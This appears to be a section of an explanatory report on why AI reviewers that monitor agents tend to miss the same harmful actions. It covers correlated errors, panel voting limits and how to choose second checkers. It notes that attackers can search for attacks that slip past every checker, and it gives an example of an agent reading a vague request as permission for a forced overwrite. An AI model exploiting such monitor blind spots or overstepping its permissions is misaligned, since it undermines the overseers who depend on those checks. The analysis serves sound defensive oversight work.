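Software engineers faced this problem decades before anyone used language models as reviewers. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs the programs side by side and uses the majority's output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to write.

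By the 1980s, some safety systems used two programs. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways switched the signals to red if its two programs gave different results. This protected passengers from a fault in one program, but if both made the same mistake, their results would match and the signal would stay green.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all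 27 on a million more random cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

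When failures are rare, even a modest correlation can greatly increase joint failures. In one pair of programs, the one from Virginia failed 2,297 times and the one from Irvine failed 936 times. If they had failed independently, they would be expected to share about two failures, but they shared 325, roughly 150 times as many. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of only 0.22 for this pair.

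About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of mathematics, because the specification was clear on both points.

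The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method criticized the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes it as a test of one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent.

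#### Cases that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. They defined θ(*x*) as the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. Two programs picked at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so over all inputs

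joint failure rate = *p*² + Var(θ)

where *p* is the average failure rate. The two programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

The same reasoning applies to AI reviewers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 90 of the day's 100 harmful actions are crude and 10 are subtle, and that every available reviewer misses 2% of the crude ones and 82% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer misses 10% overall. Two reviewers with no connection to each other both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8% of the harmful actions, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64 between their misses. A very large panel that votes by majority catches every crude action and misses every subtle one, so it misses 10 a day, as many as a single reviewer. Flagging every action that any of ten reviewers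 flags would reduce the misses to about 1.4 a day, but it would raise about 39,000 false alarms if the reviewers' false alarms are independent.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much error the usual assumption of independent failures could cause. They lacked data on how difficulty varies between inputs, so they assumed a distribution in which most inputs cause no failures and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Under this distribution, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. An engineer who assumed independence would calculate that 5 programs are enough to keep the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but it would take 17.

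#### Common causes

Hardware engineers call a single event that disables several components a *common-cause failure*. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists contamination, miscalibration and poor maintenance as typical causes. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, say the nuclear industry led the work on such failures and date its first guideline to 1975.

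The *beta factor*, β, is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If each of two components fails with probability *p*, both fail with a probability of roughly β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)². When *p* is small, the first term dominates. With *p* = 1% and β = 10%, the pair fails about 0.11% of the time, 11 times as often as if the failures were independent. The beta factor plays much the same role as *r* in the joint-miss formula. For AI reviewers, a common cause might be the same gap in their training data, the same badly worded instructions or the same misleading log.

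### How many votes a panel is worth

A company with a larger panel can express the overlap as an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent checkers that would carry as much information as its correlated ones. Suppose *k* checkers vote, each vote has variance σ², and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of the total is *k*σ² from the individual votes plus *k*(*k* − 1)*r*σ² from the pairs. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average vote, σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The average of *n* independent votes has variance σ²/*n*, and the two are equal when

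*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Survey statisticians have long used this formula for samples in which people resemble each other, such as members of one household. Kohli applied it to the nine models and found that, with an average correlation of 0.391, they were worth about 2.2 votes. Five models would be worth about 2.0. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation no panel could be worth more than about 2.6 votes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the same kind of limit for numerical estimates with correlated errors.

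The effective number of votes describes how much the average vote scatters, and a company can't use it to calculate a miss rate. For two checkers with *r* = 0.39, the effective number is 1.44. If each checker has a 10% miss rate, raising 10% to the power 1.44 gives 3.6%, but the true joint miss rate is 4.5%.

### An error floor for the whole panel

The limit on effective votes suggests that some errors will remain however many models vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, February 2026) proves this for a specific model of correlated errors and shows that no rule for combining the votes can remove the remaining errors.

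In their setup, each case has a random ease *U* that all the models share, and each model *j* has its own luck, *V*ⱼ. Both follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A model errs when √ρ·*U* + √(1 − ρ)·*V*ⱼ falls below a cutoff set to give every model the same accuracy α. A higher ρ makes the outcome depend more on the case and less on luck.

Once *U* is fixed, only luck differs between the models, so their errors are independent. In an infinitely large panel, the share of wrong votes is then completely determined by *U*. If the case is hard enough, that share is above one half and the majority is wrong. The probability of drawing such a case is

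error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

A cleverer rule for combining the votes doesn't help, because harmless and harmful cases can produce the same votes. If 70% of the panel votes "allow", the case could be a harmless one that 30% of the models got wrong or a harmful one that 70% got wrong. The best any rule can do is assume the likelier explanation, which is that the majority is right. The panel's error floor is therefore the Bayes error of deciding from the votes alone.

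For models that are each wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives these floors:

| Hidden correlation ρ | Error rate of an infinitely large panel |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% |
| 0.68 | 6.0% |
| 0.9 | 8.8% |

The ρ in this table is the correlation between the hidden scores, which is larger than the correlation *r* between the errors. For models that are wrong 10% of the time, *r* = 0.39 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.68, which gives a floor of 6%. Putting 0.39 into the formula as ρ would wrongly give a floor of 2%.

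The theorem assumes yes-or-no questions with each answer correct half the time, models with equal accuracy and equal correlations, errors that are equally likely for either answer, and a single shared factor. The running example breaks several of these assumptions. Harm is rare, and the reviewer is much more likely to miss a harmful action than to flag a harmless one, so 6% isn't an estimate of what a large panel would miss. The floor also combines misses and false alarms. Under the theorem's assumptions, with a rule that flags an action if any model does, misses would approach zero as the panel grew, but false alarms would approach 100%. The reason for the floor also applies in other settings. If some harmful and harmless actions get the same votes, no rule based only on the votes can tell them apart.

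Eckhardt and Lee found a similar floor for N-version programs in 1985. As the number of versions grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the probability of getting an input on which more than half of all programmers' versions would fail. Inputs on which exactly half would fail count at half weight. In one of their hypothetical examples, the failure rate could never fall below 5 in a million. In another, seven versions did better than any larger number, because extra versions helped on easy inputs but made failure more likely on hard ones.

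Experiments with language models agree with the theory. Turkmen and colleagues combined up to 12 models on medical questions. The error rate was lowest with five models, at 16.3%, compared with about 17% for the best single model. Larger panels did worse, partly because the combining rule had to learn from data how to treat each pattern of votes, and every extra model doubles the number of patterns. Kohli tried established methods of weighting the nine models' votes. Even with the correct answers available for setting the weights, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

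### A million steps without an error

Voting can still work very well when the errors are close to independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models had to produce the whole solution at once, and their success rate fell to zero beyond about six disks. A single mistake is enough to ruin the solution, and a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would make about 1,000 mistakes in the full puzzle.

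Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking for answers to the same step until one answer had *k* more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

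*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

The system required a lead of *k* = 3 votes. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the wrong answer then wins about once in a billion steps, which leaves roughly a 0.1% chance of any error in the whole puzzle. The system solved the puzzle without error. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

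They also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) or in the wrong format, and asked again. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Such answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Without this filter, that number was much higher than independent errors would produce. A few steps remained unusually difficult for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

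The puzzle suits this method because each step is small and has one right answer, and the system can compare two answers exactly. The errors were also mostly random; when the model answered 10,000 sample steps twice, it got no step wrong both times. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. They expect tasks where the model must find a strategy to be harder, because some steps may involve uncertainty that voting cannot remove.

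A company could apply the same voting rule to its reviewer. If the reviewer had a 10% chance of missing each harmful action on each reading, independent of its other readings, waiting until one verdict led by three votes would cut misses from 10 a day to about one a week, with fewer than four readings per action on average.

Having the same reviewer read the material again is like adding a second checker with independent random errors but the same systematic ones, so it removes only the random errors. The method therefore suits narrow questions that the reviewer nearly always gets right, such as whether a command deletes anything outside the project folder. It does little to settle whether "Clean up the PR" permits a forced overwrite, because a reviewer that reads too much into the phrase will probably do so every time.

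## How often different models make the same mistakes

To catch a reviewer's systematic errors, a company needs a checker that doesn't make them, and the obvious candidate is a different model. Researchers have measured how often different models err together, but mostly on exam questions and true-or-false claims, because many of these are available with known answers. Models erred together on those tasks often enough to be worrying, but it is less clear how far the results apply to a reviewer of agents.

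### Choosing the same wrong answer

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It used the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

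Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, and random choice would produce a match 12.7% of the time. The average pair matched 42.3% of the time.

A few pairs of models were nearly identical. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A company that buys from two vendors therefore can't be sure that it has two different models.

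Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more matching. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the match rate, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 74% of the time, even if they came from different companies.

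This measure covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it doesn't show how often that happens. A reviewer that answers "allow" or "block" can give only one wrong answer in each case. Two such reviewers always match when both are wrong, so they would score 100% even if their errors were independent. A useful comparison of these reviewers has to measure whether they fail on the same cases.

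*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an analysis of 37 models, reports that all of them failed on the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If the models' errors had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no question that all 37 missed, even if each model had got 70% of the questions wrong. On some of the 160, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, while on others their wrong answers were spread about as widely as if they had chosen at random.

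### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called *CAPA* (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) that removes this effect:

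CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same answer option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For each question, this chance is the product of the two models' probabilities for an option, summed over all the options.

The chance agreement is what two independent models of the same quality would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and every question has *m* options, it is

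chance agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*m* − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models pick the right option. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong one, assuming each spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike.

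If two checkers each miss 10 of the company's 100 daily harmful actions, and 4.5 of those misses are shared on average, then both catch the same 84.5 and they agree on 89%. With two options, the agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so CAPA is (0.89 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.39, which is also their error correlation. The two measures are equal for any pair of yes-or-no checkers with the same error rate, but they differ when there are more options, because CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

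Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA, which agrees with what Kim and colleagues found using a different measure. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause of the trend.

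Using two checkers can become more reliable even as their mistakes become more correlated, if each checker also misses less. If a new generation of models cut the miss rate from 10% to 2% while the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.6, two checkers would jointly miss about 1.2% of harmful actions instead of 4.5%. This would be true even though the second checker would catch a smaller share of what the first one missed.

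### When one model judges another

A reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. If an agent takes "Clean up the PR" as permission to force an overwrite, a reviewer that reads the phrase the same way will approve the command.

Kim and colleagues tested a simple version of this by using a strong model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's developer. The method also understated the accuracy of models stronger than the judge, because their right answers counted as wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

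Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher grades to models that were more similar to them, as measured by CAPA on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Accuracy explains part of this, because better models deserve higher grades and also tend to resemble a good judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between grades and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as right. It marked only 67% of a Llama model's answers as right, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model had scored 41%.

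Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. Shared errors could produce the pattern without the favoritism the name suggests. If a judge model marks a false claim as correct, it will do so for any model that makes the claim, and models similar to the judge make it more often.

Models with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two "decision models", which write no text and only return probabilities for a fixed set of permitted answers. All of them graded texts against rubrics, which are lists of criteria. The study took the 84 most confident errors of a decision model called Jev, 12 from each of seven data sets, and checked how three language models had graded the same items. Of the 252 grades, 242 (96.0%)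 repeated Jev's error. The expected share was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and correct grade. The language models repeated the errors of the second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% of the time, against an expected 47.9%.

The items behind these numbers may not have had clear right answers. Several people had graded 72 of Jev's 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those. The overlap also varied, and on a set of essays by language learners, the models repeated the Decider's errors no more often than expected. Even there, all 36 of the models' grades were wrong in the same direction as the Decider's, often by more, so the models would have been useless as a second opinion on those essays.

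### Whether a panel beats its best member

If models' errors were independent, a voting panel should easily beat each of its members. Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

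The nine models on this panel, which are the ones from the earlier calculation, had an average error correlation of 0.39, making them worth 2.18 effective votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar data sets the panel did worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other.

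Unanimity was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. A unanimous panel was therefore wrong about once in 11 cases, compared with about once in 5,000 if the judges had been independent. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong answer.

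Kohli varied the test to see whether the judges would still make the same mistakes. Rewording the instructions, reordering the options and adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike, with a correlation of 0.46. The correlation was 0.44 when they had to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Judges from the same family were only slightly more alike than judges from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the full panel of nine judges was worth.

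Majority voting was also less accurate than the best model on legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure is hard to interpret because agreement is easy to reach on questions that only one or two models got wrong.

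Manrique and colleagues attribute the panel's loss to correlated errors, and point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. That figure means very little, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The loss also has a second cause, which is that the vote counted the weakest models, which were right less than 60% of the time, equally with the strongest. The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%, and the vote still did better than 11 of them. Voting would therefore have helped someone who didn't know in advance which model was best at Colombian law.

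### Reading activations instead of answers

All the studies so far compared what models write. Two models could give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, so looking inside them might reveal errors that can't be seen in their answers. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. To build one, researchers collect the activations for claims they know to be true or false and fit a rule that separates the two groups.

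Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with written answers for 15 models from five families, on five data sets. The task was to decide whether a claim was true, so a joint miss was a false claim that two models both accepted. The models answered "yes" much more readily than the probes did, so the researchers first adjusted the thresholds to make both methods accept the same share of claims.

Pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their answers, and 9.1% when judged by their probes. In the joint-miss formula, the part that independent errors would produce fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part added by correlation changed little, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation was 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for the probes. The probes therefore helped because they were more accurate; their errors were no more independent than the answers' errors. The comparison somewhat favors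 the probes, because they were trained on labeled examples and the models answered without any.

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed the number of joint misses. Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of probe:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Probe based on average activations: error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Joint misses, share of false claims | 9.8% | 8.9% |
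| Probe based on logistic regression: error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Joint misses, share of false claims | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With the second probe, pairs from different families had more joint misses than pairs from the same family, even though their errors were less correlated. This is partly an accident of the sample, because two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixing families reduced joint misses by about one percentage point with the first probe and not at all with the second. Correlation accounts for only about half of the joint misses, so a modest drop in correlation can't reduce them much. The choice of pair mattered far more, since joint misses ranged from 0.5% for some combinations of models and data sets to 29% for others.

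### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Counting joint misses normally requires knowing the right answers, which a company doesn't have for its live traffic. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to count some joint misses without those answers, using pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true. One such pair is "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody has checked which. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same falsehood. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on their joint miss rate.

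Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The check finds only those 6, so it gives a lower bound of 6%, while the real rate is 10%.

The simplest kind of error that the check can't detect is for both models to accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent and look the same as those of two models that are right. No other analysis of the same answers could raise the bound, because if the labels "true" and "false" were swapped between the two claims, both models would be right and their answers would be exactly the same.

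A company could check two reviewers by asking each to judge two opposite statements, such as "The user permitted this deletion" and "The user did not permit this deletion". If the reviewers accept both statements, the check has exposed a problem. But if both confidently misread a vague request as permission, they will accept the first statement and reject the second, and the check will find nothing.

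How much the check finds depends on the models. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the tendency to say "yes", the check caught 30% to 78% of the joint misses in written answers, depending on the data set, and 5% to 77% for probes. The most consistent checkers get the lowest bounds, so a bound near zero could mean that the models share very few errors or that their shared errors are very consistent. The method also fails if both claims in a pair are true or both are false.

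Probes can help find the false claims that both of them accept, because each probe's score shows how far a claim was from that probe's threshold. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. About 23% of the closest tenth were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both accepted.

### How well these figures apply to oversight

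#### Errors in the answer key

Wrong labels in a test set can make two checkers' errors look correlated. Suppose two independent checkers each miss 5% of harmful actions, and a test set contains 1,000 actions labeled harmful, but 50 of them are harmless. Both checkers correctly let those 50 through, so those actions count as misses by both. Each checker's measured miss rate is then nearly 10%, and the measured correlation between their misses is 0.49, although the true correlation is zero.

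Wrong labels probably don't explain most of what Kohli found. If all nine judges had given the better answer wherever the label was wrong, all nine would have been scored as wrong on those items. All nine were scored as wrong on only 51 items, and even if all 51 labels were wrong, they alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.11. Gorbett and colleagues also found a higher correlation between written answers on simple factual statements, where labels are almost always right (0.28), than on their noisiest data set (0.24).

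Some definitions of error make models' errors correlate even when the labels are perfect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Spiro defined each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77.

But each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so their errors can be correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated. For example, two forecasters could each answer every question with their own random number between 0 and 1. If half of the outcomes were "yes", the outcomes would contribute 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's errors, and the random forecasts would contribute only about 0.083. The correlation between their errors would be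 0.25/0.333 = 0.75. The figure of 0.77 is therefore almost no evidence of shared bias. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

Kim and colleagues' third data set has a similar problem. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The correlation of about 0.65 between their errors comes from subtracting the same human rating from each model's rating.

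#### Difficult and ambiguous cases

If two models both miss a harmful action only because the case is hard, the action still gets through. Shared difficulty is a problem mainly when someone applies a correlation measured on one set of cases to another. In the earlier example with 90 crude attacks and 10 subtle ones, the correlation between the two reviewers was 0.64 across all 100 attacks but zero within each group. A company that tested its reviewers only on crude attacks would conclude that they were independent.

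When competent people disagree about a case, a model that departs from the majority may not really be wrong, and several models may share a reasonable reading that most annotators didn't. Kohli checked this with the 179 sentence pairs on which at least 80% of the annotators agreed. On those pairs, the nine judges were worth 2.67 independent votes (a correlation of about 0.30), up from 2.18. So the judges' errors overlapped less on clearer cases, but not by much.

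Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the data set, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between their errors. The models' correlations on the same data sets were 0.33 to 0.39. The comparison favors people because the annotators' own majority defined the right answers, but it still suggests that what people find hard or unclear explains at most about half of the overlap in models' errors.

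#### Old models and unfamiliar tasks

Many of the tested models are old. Spiro's date from 2024, and Gorbett and colleagues included GPT-J, which came out in 2021. But there is no sign that newer models' mistakes overlap less. Rao and Callison-Burch tested language models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both current in 2026. When they replaced the three models with more expensive ones from the same vendors, 94.8% of the grades still repeated Jev's confident errors.

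The bigger gap is that few studies have measured shared errors in monitoring tasks, such as deciding whether an agent had permission to delete a branch. That is very different from deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) did measure shared errors in monitoring. It found that better monitors agreed with one another more, and that mixing model families did not measurably improve detection. Producing more evidence would take little extra work. Kim and colleagues note that the data used to score models one at a time are enough to measure how their errors overlap, so anyone who tests several reviewers on the same transcripts could also report how often they miss the same problems.

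In the meantime, the published correlations give at least a rough idea of what a second checker might do. The last column applies each one to two checkers that each miss 10 of the company's 100 daily harmful actions:

| Task | Error correlation | Joint misses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, for comparison | 0 | 1.0 |
| True-or-false claims, written answers (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.25 | 3.3 |
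| Relations between sentences, three data sets (Kohli) | 0.33 to 0.39 | 4.0 to 4.5 |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers (Kohli) | 0.44 | 5.0 |

At these correlations, the second checker would still catch between half and two-thirds of what the first one missed, compared with 90% if their mistakes were independent.

Some results are more encouraging. On simple factual statements, Gorbett and colleagues found that in a typical pair of logistic-regression probes, the other probe disagreed with the better one on 88% of the better one's errors. Across all five data sets, the average was 39%. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had been less alike at the start, which suggests that the smaller one had learned things the larger one hadn't.

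Nobody designed the questions in these studies to get past two checkers at once. Someone who can test attacks on both checkers will keep only the ones that neither catches. The company's protection then depends on how long it takes to find such an attack, and a correlation measured on ordinary questions doesn't show that.

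## Choosing checkers that miss different things

A company that wants a second checker usually has several candidates, such as another vendor's model, an older version of its own reviewer, or a simple rule. It needs the one that catches the most errors that the reviewer misses. To find it, the company has to test the candidates together with the reviewer, because neither a candidate's own miss rate nor its error correlation with the reviewer is enough to identify the best one.

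### Counting the joint misses

The company runs every candidate on the same labeled cases, some harmful and some harmless, and records the verdicts in a table with one row per case and one column per candidate. A candidate with an adjustable threshold gets one column per setting. If a flag from either checker will block an action, a pair's joint misses are the harmful rows where both columns show "allow", and its false alarms are the harmless rows where at least one column shows "flag". The company drops the pairs with more false alarms than it can tolerate and picks the remaining pair with the fewest joint misses.

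Suppose the reviewer in the running example misses 100 of 1,000 harmful test cases, and the company is considering four partners for it:

| Second checker | Its own misses | Error correlation with the reviewer | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 100 | 0.36 | 42 |
| Different family, equally accurate | 100 | 0.26 | 33 |
| Same family, half the misses | 50 | 0.36 | 29 |
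| Different family, much weaker | 300 | 0.10 | 44 |

The correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across families are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one kind of probe. The other inputs are invented, and the joint misses are calculated with the joint-miss formula. The checker with the lowest correlation is the worst choice because it misses so much on its own.

Using a checker from a different model family lowers the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. A same-family checker would do equally well if it missed 6.6% of harmful cases instead of 10%, and at 5% the joint rate would fall to 2.9%. The different-family checker loses its advantage if it misses more than about 15% of harmful cases. More accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, so the correlation might rise above 0.36, but the same-family checker with the 5% miss rate is still better than the different-family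 one as long as the correlation is below about 0.43.

False alarms can still reverse the ranking. The difference between a 3.3% and a 2.9% miss rate is about half a harmful action a day. If a miss costs $50,000 and a needless review costs $5, the lower miss rate justifies at most about 4,900 extra false alarms a day.

Only the 100 cases that the reviewer missed help compare the candidates on joint misses. If the company has already chosen its reviewer, it can save effort by collecting that reviewer's known misses and testing the candidates on those. A result of 33 against 29 could easily be chance, and confirming such a small difference would take many thousands of harmful cases. Ten candidates also form 45 pairs, and the best-scoring pair will usually look better than it is, so the company should measure that pair again on fresh cases.

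### Panels of three or more

With three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how many harmful actions get past all of them. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 of the day's 100 harmful actions, and every pair shares 4 misses, a correlation of 0.33. If every pair shares the same 4, then 4 harmful actions get past all three checkers, but if each pair shares a different 4, none do.

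Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this in general and found that it matters in practice. In one test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%, while calculations from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but the calculation was right for pairs and underestimated shared failures by more as panels grew. The calculation uses the same bell-curve model as the error floor of Turkmen and colleagues, so their floor may be too low for large panels. The company should count the cases that every member misses rather than estimate them.

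Turkmen and colleagues also compared ways of building a panel one model at a time. Their method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the model that contributes the most new information about the right answer. It produced the five-model panel with the 16.3% error rate on medical questions. Picking models by accuracy alone put four OpenAI models on the panel and gave an error rate of 17.0%. A method that mainly avoided overlap added two models that were right only about 66% of the time as its second and third members, and its error rate leveled off at around 17.3%. These differences are small but consistent with the table above.

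Weak checkers do the most damage under majority voting, because they can outvote a strong one. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and found that the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions, and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. But among models of similar accuracy, three answers from different models beat three from the single best model by about 2.7 points. If any single flag blocks an action, a weak checker can't undo another's catch, though its false alarms will still block legitimate actions.

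### Another provider, other training or a probe

Estimates vary widely on how much using checkers from different families lowers the correlation. On Chen's hard questions, the reduction was 0.02. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, a reduction of 0.19. For two checkers that each miss 10%, these reductions would prevent between 0.2 and 1.7 missed actions a day. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, and adding a new prompt helped much less than adding a new family. Even so, the panel outperformed each of its members, which Kohli's panels mostly did not.

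Ideally, the second checker differs from both the agent and the first reviewer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared judges from four model families and found a preference linked to family in all four. This gives a company whose agent and reviewer come from one vendor an extra reason to choose a second checker from another.

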